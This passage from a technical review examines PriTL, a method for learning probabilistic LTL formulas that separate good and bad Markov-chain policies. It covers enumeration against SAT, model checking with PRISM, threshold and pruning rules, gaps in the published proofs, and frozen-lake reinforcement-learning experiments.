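Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger (2024), in *LTL learning on GPUs*, moved this kind of enumeration to graphics processors, which apply the same operation to many pieces of data at once. Their learner is complete, and they report that it handles at least 2,048 times as many traces as earlier learners and runs at least 46 times faster on average. The survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025) calls the approach perhaps the most scalable.

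Searching fewer formulas is another way to go faster. Scarlet, the tool of Raha and colleagues, leaves out U and first enumerates formulas that fix the order of events, such as F(p ∧ F q). It then combines them with "and" and "or". For example, F p ∧ F q, which fixes no order, becomes F(p ∧ F q) ∨ F(q ∧ F p). Scarlet can return a usable formula early and shorten it as it runs. But without U, it would need another way to express ¬h U a, one of the formulas PriTL learned on the frozen lake.

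The newer tool Bolt, from *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, keeps all the operators but enumerates formulas only up to size 8, because their number grows too quickly to go much further. It builds larger formulas only by joining those it already has with "and" and "or". With a limit of 60 seconds per task, Bolt solved 14,374 of 15,595 benchmark tasks on an ordinary processor, and Scarlet solved 11,468. Bolt was more than 100 times faster on over 70% of the benchmarks. The graphics-processor learner could not run 4,557 of the tasks because their traces were too long, but it solved 10,948 of the remaining 11,038, compared with 10,259 for Bolt. Bolt does not guarantee a smallest formula, though with the joining step switched off, it either found one or ran out of time.

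### Enumeration against SAT

The most direct comparison of enumeration with SAT is by Roy and Huang, who adapted PriTL's enumeration to LTL on finite traces and ran it against their SAT search on 20 target formulas over three propositions. Each search covered all sizes up to one more than the target's. Both methods found every target, with these average times and peak memory:

| Size of target | Enumeration | SAT | Memory, enumeration | Memory, SAT |
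|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.87 s | 1.63 s | 290 MB | 356 MB |
| 6 | 1.81 s | 3.03 s | 350 MB | 415 MB |
| 7 | 8.82 s | 22.35 s | 702 MB | 486 MB |

Each time includes about 0.7 seconds to start the program. When Roy and Huang extended the search for the size-7 targets to size 9, a single enumeration run took 70 seconds and about 3.5 GB of memory. Only two of eight SAT runs finished within ten minutes, but they needed less than 0.6 GB. Enumeration runs short of memory first because it has to keep every smaller formula to build larger ones.

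However, the task favoured enumeration. An active learner has to rule out every rival formula, and the SAT solver returns the same formula repeatedly because each way of numbering the formula's nodes counts as a new solution. In every SAT run that searched to size 9 or 10, the program already had a correct formula and spent the remaining time excluding these duplicates. PriTL needs only the smallest consistent formulas, so the gap between the two methods could be narrower for that purpose.

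Roy and Huang also made the pruning lighter by dropping the test for logical equivalence. Their program discards a joined formula if its operands are written identically or are a proposition and its negation, or if it has one of a few forms with a shorter equivalent, such as G p ∧ G q, which means the same as G(p ∧ q). It generated 3.9 million formulas on average for a size-7 target. Even the lighter rules made the answers easier to recognise. Enumeration returned the target formula as originally written in 85 of 100 runs, while SAT did so in 50, and both returned an equivalent formula in their other runs.

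At that size, the active learner took about 2 microseconds to generate each formula. PriTL's longest frozen-lake task took about 24 seconds for 476 formulas, or 50 milliseconds each, nearly all of it spent computing probabilities in the 20 example chains. A faster generator would therefore barely shorten PriTL's running time, but pruning a single formula before computing its probabilities saves as much time as it takes to generate thousands.

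## Computing probabilities and choosing a threshold

For every formula that survives pruning, PriTL computes a satisfaction probability in each example chain. One equation was enough for F a on the three-state lake, because the agent's chance of success depended only on where it was. For other formulas, that chance also depends on where the agent has already been. For example, an agent that arrives at camp b has satisfied F(a ∧ F b) only if it visited a earlier. Formulas such as F G a depend on what the agent does forever after. Probabilistic model checking handles both cases by adding a small memory to the chain and working out where runs of the enlarged chain end up.

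### From a formula to an automaton

The memory is a deterministic Rabin automaton, a machine with finitely many states that processes a trace one position at a time. It is deterministic because its current state and the set of propositions true at the next position determine its next state, so each trace produces exactly one sequence of automaton states.

The automaton also has a rule for accepting infinite traces, given as a list of pairs of state sets. The automaton accepts a trace if, for at least one pair, it visits the first set only finitely often and the second set infinitely often.

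An automaton with two states is enough for both G F a and F G a. It is in state A if a was true at the latest position and in state N if a was false. For G F a, the automaton accepts a trace if the run visits A infinitely often, however often it visits N. For F G a, the run must also visit N only finitely often. Every LTL formula has an automaton of this kind that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula.

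### Joining the automaton to the chain

The automaton for X ¬a shows how the memory works. From its initial state, it moves to "pending" after the first position, whatever is true there. After the second position, it moves to "no" if a is true there and to "yes" otherwise, and it never leaves either state. It accepts a trace if it visits "yes" infinitely often.

The product chain follows the Markov chain and the automaton together. Each of its states is a pair of a chain state and an automaton state, and its transitions have the same probabilities as those of the original chain, because the automaton adds no chance of its own. Under the risky policy on the three-state lake, five pairs can occur:

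| Chain state, automaton state | Next state | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| start, pending | 0.5 to (start, yes), 0.4 to (camp, no), 0.1 to (hole, yes) | 0.6 |
| start, yes | 0.5 to itself, 0.4 to (camp, yes), 0.1 to (hole, yes) | 1 |
| camp, yes | itself | 1 |
| hole, yes | itself | 1 |
| camp, no | itself | 0 |

The camp appears twice because an agent that arrives on its first move violates X ¬a, while one that arrives later satisfies it.

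The next step is to find the bottom components of the product. A bottom component is a set of states that a run cannot leave and in which every state can be reached from every other. Here (camp, yes), (hole, yes) and (camp, no) each form a bottom component on their own. Papers such as *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) use the name "bottom strongly connected component". In an MDP, where the policy is not yet fixed, the counterpart is an end component.

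With probability 1, a run of a finite chain enters some bottom component and then visits every state in it infinitely often. Almost all runs that enter a given component therefore have the same acceptance result, so each component is either accepting or rejecting. The probability of the formula in the original chain equals the probability of reaching an accepting bottom component in the product, which *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) describes as the crux of the method.

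The remaining step is to solve a set of linear equations. States in accepting components have value 1, and states in rejecting components have value 0. The value of any other state is the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. If y is the value of (start, yes), then y = 0.5y + 0.4 + 0.1, so y = 1. The value of (start, pending) is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.6, which is the probability of X ¬a under the risky policy.

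### What the computation costs

Computation time can grow much faster with the size of the formula than with the size of the chain. The product has at most as many states as the chain's states times the automaton's, and solving the equations takes time polynomial in that number. But the automaton for a formula of size n can have up to 2^(2^O(n)) states (*Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes*, 2020).

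*Markov Chains and Unambiguous Automata* (Baier, Kiefer and colleagues, 2016) shows how large deterministic automata can become, using the property that b eventually occurs and a was true exactly k steps before the first b. A deterministic automaton needs at least 2ᵏ states for this property, because it must track which of the last k positions had a. A nondeterministic automaton, which can guess when b is coming, needs only k + 1. Guessing normally makes the probability calculation wrong, because one trace can have several accepting runs, and adding up their probabilities counts the trace more than once. The paper gives a polynomial-time method for calculating the probability with unambiguous automata, in which no trace has more than one accepting run. Translating LTL into unambiguous automata involves a single exponential increase in size instead of a double one.

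PriTL uses deterministic automata, but its limits on formulas keep the automata small. The usual formula for the property about a and b nests k X's inside a U, so a nesting depth of 2 allows only k = 1.

PriTL leaves both the translation and the equations to PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker. By default, PRISM builds the automaton with its own version of the translator ltl2dstar, though it can skip the automaton for simple formulas. The choice of translator can greatly affect the size of the product and the analysis time. In an example from the Technical University of Munich, ltl2dstar produced an automaton with 102 states for a formula about a protocol model with 2,368 states. The product had 32,224 states, and the analysis took 18 seconds. For the same formula, the translator Rabinizer 3 produced an automaton with 9 states and a product with 6,044, and the analysis took 2.7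 seconds. The model was an MDP, but the product grows in the same way for a Markov chain.

The frozen-lake chains average between 45 and 160 states, depending on the task, far fewer than the 10⁷ to 10⁸ that PRISM can handle with its default settings on an ordinary computer. The computation takes time because there are many probabilities to compute. The longest task required 9,520, at roughly 2.5 milliseconds each. To save time, Roy and colleagues send formulas to PRISM in batches and keep its Java process running between calls.

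### How accurate the probabilities are

By default, PRISM approximates the solution to the equations by starting from a guess and improving it repeatedly, because direct methods such as Gaussian elimination scale badly to large systems. The simplest version, applied to x = 0.4 + 0.5x with a first guess of 0, gives 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 and so on towards 0.8. According to the PRISM manual page *Solution methods and options*, the program stops by default when no value changes by more than one part in a million between rounds.

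The error can be large even when the last change is small. If the agent stays at the start with probability r on each move, the remaining error in this simple iteration is r/(1 − r) times the last change. The error therefore equals the last change for the risky policy (r = 0.5) and is about 2.3 times as large for the cautious one (r = 0.7). For an agent that stays put 99.9% of the time, it is 999 times as large, so a last change of 10⁻⁶ leaves an error of about 0.001. Baier, Klein and colleagues report a much larger error in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, where PRISM returned a probability of about 0.1943 instead of 0.5 on an MDP with 41 states.

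Their remedy is interval iteration, which computes one sequence that approaches the true value from below and another that approaches it from above. In the example, the upper sequence starts at 1 and continues with 0.9, 0.85 and 0.825. The true value always lies between the two sequences, so the distance between them bounds the error. PRISM offers this as an option for Markov chains too.

Roy and colleagues do not list that option among their settings. They raised the maximum number of rounds from PRISM's default of 10,000 to 1,000,000 to ensure convergence. This lets PRISM run longer before it reports an error, but it does not make the stopping test stricter, so PriTL's probabilities have no guaranteed error bound. PriTL's threshold rule leaves some room for error, and a user can recompute the final formula's probabilities with interval iteration, which takes one computation per example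 chain instead of thousands.

### The threshold rule

Once PriTL has a formula's probability in every example, it needs only two of the numbers. Let p be the lowest probability among the positive chains and n the highest among the negative ones. PriTL accepts the formula φ if

p − n > δ,

where δ is the tolerance, and returns P>m[φ] with the threshold m = (p + n)/2. Every positive chain then has a probability above m and every negative chain has one below it, so the formula is consistent with the examples.

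Any threshold between n and p would fit the examples equally well. Roy and colleagues choose the midpoint to reduce overfitting, since a threshold just below p would exclude a new policy only slightly worse than the worst positive example. The midpoint also protects against numerical errors. With δ = 0.05, every example is more than 0.025 from the threshold, so errors smaller than 0.025 cannot put an example on the wrong side.

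On the three-state lake, with the cautious policy positive, the risky policy negative and δ = 0.05, four formulas of size 2 pass:

| Consistent formula | Gap |
|---|---|
| P>0.883[F a] | 0.167 |
| P>0.883[G ¬h] | 0.167 |
| P>0.655[X ¬a] | 0.11 |
| P>0.945[X ¬h] | 0.09 |

The formula with the highest threshold, P>0.945[X ¬h], has the narrowest gap because a single step is unlikely to end in the hole under either policy. For the same reason, the formula is less demanding than its threshold suggests.

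The published pseudocode stops at the first formula that passes, which could be any of the four, depending on the enumeration order. In the experiments, PriTL instead compares the gaps of all the smallest consistent formulas. Here, F a and G ¬h remain tied.

One frozen-lake task also ended in a tie, between P>0.49[F G a] and P>0.49[G F a]. These formulas have different meanings, but their probabilities are equal in any chain where each bottom component has a true in all of its states or in none. This is because G F a holds on almost every run that enters a bottom component with a true in at least one state, while F G a requires a to be true in all of that component's states. More examples of that kind would not break the tie; that would take a policy that keeps leaving the camp and coming back.

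The threshold depends on the negative policies as well as the positive ones, so it doesn't describe how well the positive policies perform. In the task that produced P>0.76[G ¬h], Roy and colleagues kept only positive policies that reached the camp and avoided the holes with probability above 0.99. Since 0.76 is a midpoint, the best negative policy must have avoided the holes with probability a little above 0.5. No policy in the sample had a probability close to 0.76, and adding a better negative policy would have raised the threshold without any change in the positive ones.

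### What the tolerance excludes

Suppose a formula's lowest probability on the positive policies is 0.95 and its highest on the negative policies is 0.93. Without a tolerance, PriTL would accept the formula with a threshold of 0.94, although the two probabilities differ by only 0.02. With δ = 0.05, it rejects the formula because the difference is smaller than δ.

In the office world, the tolerance rules out the misleading formula P>0.055[G ¬office], which has a gap of only 0.01. Roy and colleagues illustrate the tolerance with F office instead, but that formula has a gap of 0.94 − 1.0 = −0.06, so it would fail even with no tolerance.

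The tolerance can also exclude differences that matter when failures are rare. Suppose a good policy falls into a hole on 0.1% of its runs and a bad one on 4%. The bad policy fails forty times as often, but the gap for G ¬h is only 0.999 − 0.96 = 0.039, so PriTL rejects the formula at δ = 0.05. The rule compares absolute differences, so it treats 0.1% against 4% much like 50% against 54%. A user who cares about rare failures would need a smaller δ, which would likely produce more formulas that pick out incidental differences. Roy and colleagues allow any value between 0 and 0.1 and use 0.05 in all their experiments.

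### Why one comparison sign is enough

PLTL+ allows <, >, ≤ and ≥, but PriTL only produces thresholds with >. It does not need ≥ because no example's probability equals the threshold, and it does not need upper bounds because P<p[φ] is equivalent to P>1−p[¬φ].

On the three-state lake, this rewriting keeps all four answers at size 2. If the risky policy becomes the positive example, they become F h, G ¬a, X a and X h. F h and G ¬a have probability 0.2 under the risky policy and 0.033 under the cautious one, so the gap is still 0.167 and the new threshold is 0.117.

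Leaving out P< does matter for U, because a U b has size 3 in PriTL's grammar and its negation has size 8. If a U b is likely under the positive policies and unlikely under the negative ones, PriTL can return P>m[a U b]. If the two groups are swapped, the natural description is P<m[a U b], which PriTL can write only with the longer negation. It may find a different, smaller formula first, or reach the size bound K and find nothing. The choice of which group to call positive can therefore change the answer, even though the examples contain the same information.

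### Discarding formulas for good

Failing the threshold test does not make a formula useless. The literal a fails on the three-state lake, but F a, built from it, succeeds. PriTL therefore discards a failed formula only if one of two conditions holds:

- It has probability zero from every state of every positive chain.
- It has probability 1 from every state of every negative chain.

The conditions cover every state, not only the initial one, because a formula inside an operator such as F can be evaluated anywhere along a run. From the camp, a has probability 1, so PriTL keeps it. But a ∧ h has probability zero from every state, so PriTL never builds F(a ∧ h), G(a ∧ h) or any other formula that contains it. The probability from a state is zero exactly when no path in the product leads from it to an accepting bottom component, and 1 exactly when no path leads to a rejecting one. A program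 can check both conditions without rounding errors by searching the graph.

Discarding a formula is safe only if no smallest answer contains it. Roy and colleagues state this as a lemma for the condition on positive chains and note that a similar argument covers the negative ones. Their proof, in the appendix of the extended version, starts from the claim that a formula has probability zero from a state if and only if no path from that state satisfies it.

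The formula G(¬a ∧ ¬h) on the three-state lake is a counterexample to this claim. It has probability zero from every state, but the path that stays at the start forever satisfies it. Katoen, in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, uses the same kind of path to show that "with positive probability, always a" differs from "on some path, always a".

The proof has a second gap. For a discarded formula φ and another formula χ, it shows that φ ∨ χ and χ have the same probability in the positive chains, and concludes that the shorter χ can replace φ ∨ χ. It does not cover the replacement's effect in the negative chains, where φ may be quite likely.

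The lemma is true, and a slightly different argument proves it. Suppose φ has probability zero from every state of every positive chain. At any given position of a run, the chain is in one of its states, so the probability that φ holds at that position is zero. A run has countably many positions, and a countable union of events of probability zero has probability zero, so, with probability 1, φ holds at no position of the run.

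On such a run, replacing φ with "false" inside any larger formula ψ does not change whether ψ holds. The resulting formula ψ′ has the same probability as ψ in every positive chain, so p stays the same.

For the negative chains, the argument uses the monotonicity of X, F, G, U, ∧ and ∨. Making an operand true at fewer positions never makes the result true at more. Negation is not monotone, but it occurs only inside literals, which the enumeration treats as single units. Every trace that satisfies ψ′ therefore also satisfies ψ, so n cannot rise when ψ′ replaces ψ. The gap for ψ′ is at least as wide as the gap for ψ.

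Finally, ψ′ simplifies to something shorter than ψ:

- X, F and G applied to "false" give "false", as do false ∧ χ and χ U false.
- Both false ∨ χ and false U χ reduce to χ.

If the whole of ψ′ reduces to "false", it has probability zero in the positive chains, so its gap cannot be positive. The gap for ψ is no wider, so it cannot be positive either. Otherwise, the simplification leaves a shorter formula that separates the examples at least as well as ψ and is nested no more deeply. In both cases, ψ is not a smallest consistent formula.

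The condition on negative chains works the same way, with "true" in place of "false". The replacement leaves n unchanged and can only raise p. Here true U χ simplifies to F χ instead of χ, but F χ is still shorter than φ U χ. The reasoning also covers formulas in PLTL+ that use only >, since "and" and "or" are monotone too.

The rule eliminates the most formulas when it applies to a literal. For example, if no positive policy can ever reach a hole, h has probability zero from every state of every positive chain, and PriTL discards it at size 1. This reduces the number of formulas up to size 3 from 186 to 140 before any other pruning, and the reduction grows with size. PriTL can still build G ¬h, because ¬h is a separate literal. PriTL keeps the remaining failed formulas because it can build larger ones from them, and because two formulas that each fail alone may separate the examples when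 joined by "and" or "or".

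## Combining formulas, and what the algorithm guarantees

PriTL's last stage combines formulas that fail the threshold test on their own. Raha and colleagues devised this step, Boolean set cover, for Scarlet, where the examples are single traces. An early version of their work, *Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Formulas in Linear Temporal Logic*, appeared in 2021, followed by the conference paper in 2022 and an article on the tool in the Journal of Open Source Software in 2024. Roy and colleagues adapted the step to Markov chains by giving each formula a probability threshold.

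Set cover is the problem of choosing a few sets that together contain every element of a larger set. Here, each formula stands for the set of examples that satisfy it, "or" takes the union of two sets, and "and" takes their overlap. The goal is to find a combination that covers exactly the positive examples.

Joining formulas takes much less computation outside the brackets than inside. The probabilities of F a and F b do not determine the probability of F a ∧ F b, so PriTL has to run the model checker on that formula. But whether a chain satisfies P>x[F a] ∧ P>y[F b] depends only on whether it satisfies each part, so PriTL can reuse the probabilities it has already computed.

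### Thresholds, scores and pairs

After measuring the formulas of each size, PriTL does four things with the ones it kept:

1. It drops any formula whose probability from the initial state is zero in every positive chain or 1 in every negative chain. Such a formula can still be useful inside a larger LTL formula, but joining it to another one with "and" or "or" gains nothing.
2. For each remaining formula φ, it chooses the threshold r that classifies the most examples correctly. A positive chain counts as correct if its probability is above r, and a negative one if its probability is below r. One pass through the sorted probabilities is enough to find the best r.
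3. It gives P>r[φ] the score c / (1 + √size), where c is the number of correct examples.
4. It takes the L formulas with the highest scores and joins each of them to every formula in the pool, once with "and" and once with "or". Roy and colleagues set L to 10.

Take four policies with these probabilities of reaching the two camps:

| Policy | Label | F a | F b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1 | positive | 0.95 | 0.95 |
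| Good 2 | positive | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Only a | negative | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Only b | negative | 0.10 | 0.95 |

F a has a gap of zero, because the policy that reliably reaches only a does as well on it as the good ones. F b fails for the same reason. With a threshold anywhere between 0.10 and 0.95, each formula classifies three of the four policies correctly, which gives it a score of 3 / (1 + √2), or about 1.24. Roy and colleagues leave open which threshold in such a range PriTL picks. With the midpoint, the step produces

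P>0.525[F a] ∧ P>0.525[F b],

which both good policies satisfy and neither bad one does. Its size is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5.

The score favours short formulas quite strongly. A formula of size 5 that classified all four policies correctly would score 4 / (1 + √5), or 1.236, slightly less than F a scores with one mistake.

Scarlet returns combinations to the pool so that later rounds can extend them. Roy and colleagues describe PriTL's procedure as the same, but its pseudocode omits this step. As printed, it joins only two formulas at a time and cannot build a combination of three.

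### Two separate probabilities or one joint probability

Like the office-world formula, the learned combination bounds two probabilities separately, so it guarantees much less than "the agent probably visits both camps". For any two events A and B,

Pr(A and B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B) − Pr(A or B),

and the last term is at most 1. A chain that satisfies P>x[F a] ∧ P>y[F b] therefore visits both camps with probability above x + y − 1, and nothing better follows from the formula. With both thresholds at 0.525, that is 5%. A policy that visits both camps on 6% of its runs, only a on 47% and only b on the other 47% satisfies the formula.

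The single formula P>z[F a ∧ F b] bounds the joint probability directly. In the example, the good policies visit both camps with probability 0.90 to 0.95, and the bad ones with probability 0.05 to 0.10. PriTL's midpoint rule would put z at about 0.5, so the policy that visits both camps on 6% of its runs would not satisfy the formula. For the same z, P>z[F a ∧ F b] also implies both P>z[F a] and P>z[F b], so it is the stronger statement.

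The loss is smaller when the thresholds are high. On the frozen lake, PriTL learned P>0.5[F a] ∧ P>0.99[F b], which guarantees that more than 49% of runs visit both camps.

### Why PriTL never tests the single formula

P>0.5[F a ∧ F b] also has size 5, and its gap in the example is at least 0.8. PriTL doesn't return it because, when the step finds a consistent combination Φ′, the pseudocode stores Φ′ and sets K ← |Φ′| − 1, so only smaller formulas can replace Φ′.

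F a and F b have size 2, so PriTL finds their combination, F a ∧ F b, while it is still working on formulas of size 2. The combination has size 5, so the bound K drops to 4, and PriTL searches sizes 3 and 4 and stops before size 5. The new bound also excludes every other combination of size 5, so PriTL keeps the first one it found and never applies the rule that prefers the widest gap.

The published counts fit this reading. For the task that produced the combination above, Roy and colleagues report that their heuristics cut the search to 476 of 7,314 possible formulas, or 7%. But 7,314 includes all formulas up to size 5. The same count up to size 4 gives only 942, and 476 is about half of that, in line with the 27% to 60% that PriTL measured in the tasks with 186 formulas. Most of the saving therefore probably comes from the lowered bound, not from pruning.

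Lowering the bound to |Φ′| instead of |Φ′| − 1 would let PriTL compare the two kinds of answer, but it would also have to generate formulas of the largest size. A user can get most of the benefit with less computation by computing the probability of φ ∧ ψ after PriTL has returned P>x[φ] ∧ P>y[ψ]. This takes one model-checking run per example chain and shows whether the joint formula also separates the examples.

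### The tolerance does not apply to combinations

PriTL accepts a single formula only if its gap exceeds the tolerance δ. For a combination of formulas, the pseudocode checks only that it is consistent with the examples, so it can accept gaps that the tolerance was meant to exclude.

One example is the misleading office-world formula P>0.055[G ¬office]. PriTL rejects it as a single formula because its gap is only 0.01, but keeps G ¬office for the last stage, where the best threshold lies between 0.05 and 0.06 and classifies all three policies correctly. Joining P>0.055[G ¬office] by "and" to any formula that the good policy satisfies gives a consistent combination. The loop also allows PriTL to join the formula to itself, which gives a combination of size 5. The intended formula about coffee and decoration has size 8, so PriTL would stop before reaching it.

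The pseudocode leaves out details that determine whether the program behaves like this. A simple fix would be to count an example as correct only if its probability is more than δ/2 from the threshold, the margin that single formulas already have.

### What the theorem covers

Roy and colleagues state their main theorem for a sample of chains, a size bound K, a depth limit D and a tolerance δ. It has two parts:

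- Soundness: if the algorithm returns a PLTL+ formula, that formula is consistent with the sample and has size at most K.
- Completeness and minimality: if some PLTL formula of size at most K and depth at most D is consistent with the sample and has a gap above δ, the algorithm returns a minimal PLTL+ formula.

PriTL is sound because it checks every formula against every example before returning it. This guarantee is only as reliable as the computed probabilities, and it applies only to the example policies.

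The theorem guarantees completeness only if a *PLTL* formula exists, meaning a single formula with one probability bound. The proof relies on the exhaustive enumeration of LTL formulas and on the argument that PriTL discards only useless ones, but it does not mention the search for combinations. If the only consistent formulas are combinations, the theorem does not guarantee that the algorithm will find one, even when one is well within the size bound. Since the learning problem is to find a smallest PLTL+ formula, combinations included, the theorem does not establish that the algorithm fully solves it.

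The answer is also "minimal" only in a limited sense. It is never larger than the smallest single formula that meets the limits, because PriTL keeps searching for smaller single formulas after it finds a combination. But the search may have missed an even smaller combination.

### Combinations that the search overlooks

PriTL tests a pair only if at least one of its formulas is among the L best. This restriction is fairly mild, because a pair that works under "and" must contain a formula that does fairly well alone. Suppose two formulas joined by "and" correctly classify ten positive and ten negative examples. Both formulas must be true of all ten positive chains, and together they must rule out all ten negative ones. At least one formula therefore rules out five or more negative chains and classifies at least 15 of the 20 examples correctly. If that formula is short, it will probably rank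 high.

Longer formulas are more likely to be dropped. A formula of size 4 with 15 correct examples scores 5.0, while one of size 2 with only 13 correct scores 5.4, so ten short formulas can displace a longer one that is more accurate. Raising L would add little computing time on problems of this size. In the frozen-lake task, 476 formulas give only about 113,000 pairs to test, and the whole step took 0.01 of the 24 seconds.

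However, no value of L helps if the threshold is wrong. Suppose an agent should be unpredictable and walk to either camp with equal probability. It reaches a camp in one move and then stays there.

| Policy | Label | F a | F b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | positive | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mostly a | negative | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Nearly always a | negative | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Mostly b | negative | 0.10 | 0.90 |
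| Nearly always b | negative | 0.08 | 0.92 |

No single formula of any size can separate these examples. The even policy produces the same traces as an equal mixture of "mostly a" and "mostly b", so any LTL formula's probability under it is the average of its probabilities under those two. An average never exceeds the larger of the two numbers, so the gap is never positive.

The formula P>0.3[F a] ∧ P>0.3[F b] is true of the even policy and false of the other four, but the pseudocode doesn't find it. For F a, a threshold of 0.3 classifies three of the five policies correctly, while a threshold of 0.95 classifies four correctly by rejecting every policy, including the good one. PriTL therefore picks a threshold above 0.92 for F a, and does the same for F b. Both formulas are then false of all five policies, and so is any combination of them using "and" or "or". A larger K doesn't help either,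 because every other LTL formula here has probability 0 or 1, or the same probabilities as F a or F b.

The failure depends on bad policies outnumbering good ones. With four copies of the even policy, the threshold 0.3 would classify six of eight policies correctly and be selected. Roy and colleagues avoided this problem by using equal numbers of positive and negative examples throughout, but a reviewer with one trusted policy and many rejected ones would encounter it. Keeping several thresholds per formula would remove the problem.

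### Later work on set cover

The successors to Scarlet's method still work on traces. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) names Scarlet and Bolt as the tools for finite traces. Bolt is more relevant to PriTL's weaknesses because its paper, *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, studies the step of combining formulas as a separate problem.

The problem is NP-complete, so Bolt also relies on a heuristic, but it searches much more widely than PriTL. It first removes redundant formulas. A formula is redundant if a second formula, of the same length or shorter, is right on every example where the first is right, because the second can then replace the first in any combination without harm. Bolt then keeps the 100 best combinations of each size and builds larger ones from them. On tasks generated from random Boolean combinations of simple patterns, Bolt solved 1,440 of 1,499 and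 Scarlet solved 771. Scarlet did better on formulas of the form F a ∧ F b ∧ F c ∧ …, solving 1,304 of 1,800 tasks to Bolt's 1,082.

When the search fails, Bolt splits either the positive or the negative examples into two halves and solves each half separately. It joins the results with "or" if it split the positive examples and with "and" if it split the negative ones. In the worst case, it keeps splitting until each subproblem has one positive and one negative example, which a single formula must separate. This procedure always finds a combination if the pool of formulas allows one, but the result may not be short.

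A quick test shows in advance whether a suitable combination exists. One exists exactly when, for every pair of a positive and a negative example, some formula in the pool is true of the positive example and false of the negative one. The test also works for Markov chains, because a threshold can be set between any two different probabilities. For each pair, some formula must be more probable in the positive chain than in the negative one, by more than δ if small differences should be ignored. PriTL already has all the numbers this test would need. The unpredictable agent passes the test, since F b distinguishes the even policy from the two that favour a, and F a distinguishes it from the two that favour b.

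### When PriTL finds no formula

If PriTL returns nothing, the theorem implies only that no single PLTL formula over the given propositions, within the limits on size and depth, separates the examples by more than the tolerance δ. A combination of formulas may still separate them, or a formula that is longer, more deeply nested, or dependent on a fact for which there is no proposition. The examples may also differ by less than δ in a way that matters, such as in how often a rare failure occurs.

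Roy and colleagues encountered this case when they compared two versions of a secret-sharing protocol. They first state that no PLTL formula of size at most 6 and depth at most 2 has a gap above 0.05. They then conclude that PriTL can find key differences between models "or confirm their absence", a broader claim that does not follow from the theorem.

Adding the pairwise test would help explain an empty result. If a positive chain and a negative chain fail the test, no combination of the measured formulas, however long, can separate the sample at that tolerance, and the user knows which two policies are responsible. If every pair passes, a combination exists, and either PriTL missed it or the size bound was too small.

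## Experiments on trained policies and on a protocol

Roy and colleagues tested PriTL on policies that cross the frozen lake and on two versions of a contract-signing protocol. In each case they knew roughly what the formula should express, so a reader can compare the smallest consistent formula with the intended one. All experiments used a nesting depth of at most 2, a tolerance of 0.05 and L = 10, and ran on a MacBook Pro with 18 GB of memory.

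### The lake and the training algorithm

The 8 × 8 lake, with camps a and b and holes h, has the same layout as in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023). That paper presents a way to train agents on tasks written in LTL, and Roy and colleagues used its code to produce the example policies.

An LTL task is awkward for reinforcement learning because a formula such as G F a is true or false of a whole infinite run, so it isn't obvious which step should earn the reward. Shao and Kwiatkowska handle this in three steps:

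1. They translate the formula into an automaton that accepts a trace if it visits certain accepting states infinitely often.
2. The agent keeps track of the automaton's state as well as its own cell. For each such pair it learns a table of how valuable each action is, a standard technique called Q-learning.
3. The agent earns a reward only when the automaton enters an accepting state. In the experiments, the reward grows with the number of these visits, up to a cap.

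If the rewards are small enough and later rewards lose value slowly enough, the policy with the highest expected reward provably also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. This policy has finite memory, which consists of the automaton's state.

The method comes in three variants. KC uses the growing reward. CF omits it but learns more from each move by also computing the reward the move would have earned in each of the automaton's other states. CF+KC does both. Shao and Kwiatkowska ran each variant 100 times on the task of returning to either camp forever while avoiding the holes. CF and CF+KC reached the best policy after about 150,000 training steps, whereas three earlier methods had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million.

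Shao and Kwiatkowska evaluate policies with PRISM instead of looking at the rewards, so Roy and colleagues could label each policy by its computed probability of success. However, a side effect of the method could distort PriTL's results. In an example chain from Shao and Kwiatkowska, the automaton sometimes uses a step to change state while the agent stays where it is. These extra steps don't affect formulas built from F, G and U, but they change which position X refers to. None of PriTL's published answers contains X, although the search included it.

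### Right task against weaker task

The first experiment simulates a designer who forgets part of the task. Roy and colleagues trained the good policies on a full task and the bad ones on a weaker task, using CF+KC for 5,000 episodes. Every ten episodes they computed the probability that the current policy satisfied its own task, and they kept the first ten policies for which it was above 0.99. When there were two weaker tasks, they kept five bad policies from each, so every sample had ten good and ten bad policies.

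| Learned formula | Task of the bad policies | Task of the good policies | States in all 20 chains | LTL formulas measured | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P>0.76[G ¬h] | F a | F a ∧ G ¬h | 2,500 | 24 of 24 | 1.77 s |
| P>0.76[¬h U a] | F a; G ¬h | F a ∧ G ¬h | 1,900 | 110 of 186 | 3.39 s |
| P>0.49[F G a] and P>0.49[G F a], tied | F a ∧ G ¬h | F G a ∧ G ¬h | 2,700 | 112 of 186 | 4.93 s |
| P>0.5[G F ¬a] | F G a ∧ G ¬h | G F a ∧ G F ¬a ∧ G ¬h | 900 | 50 of 186 | 3.9 s |
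| P>0.5[F a] ∧ P>0.99[F b] | F a ∧ G ¬h; F b ∧ G ¬h | F a ∧ F b ∧ G ¬h | 3,200 | 476 of 7,314 | 24.1 s |

PriTL does well here. Each learned formula identifies a requirement missing from the weaker task, such as avoiding the holes, staying at the camp or visiting both camps. None describes the whole task, because PriTL searches only for a difference between the two groups. In the last three comparisons, both groups avoid the holes, so holes don't appear in the formulas.

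The thresholds can also be used to estimate how the bad policies behave. In the first comparison, if the good policies avoid the holes with probability of about 0.99, the midpoint rule gives 2 × 0.76 − 0.99 = 0.53 for the best of the bad policies, which were trained only to reach the camp, so even that policy enters a hole on nearly half of its runs.

The same calculation for P>0.76[¬h U a] shows that the agent can leave a hole in this lake. The policies trained on F a alone reach the camp on more than 99% of their runs, but they do so without entering a hole first on at most about 53%. On more than 40% of runs, then, the agent enters a hole, leaves it and reaches the camp afterwards. In the three-state example the agent could never leave the hole, so training it to reach the camp would also have trained it to avoid the hole, but here F a does not give it that reason to avoid holes.

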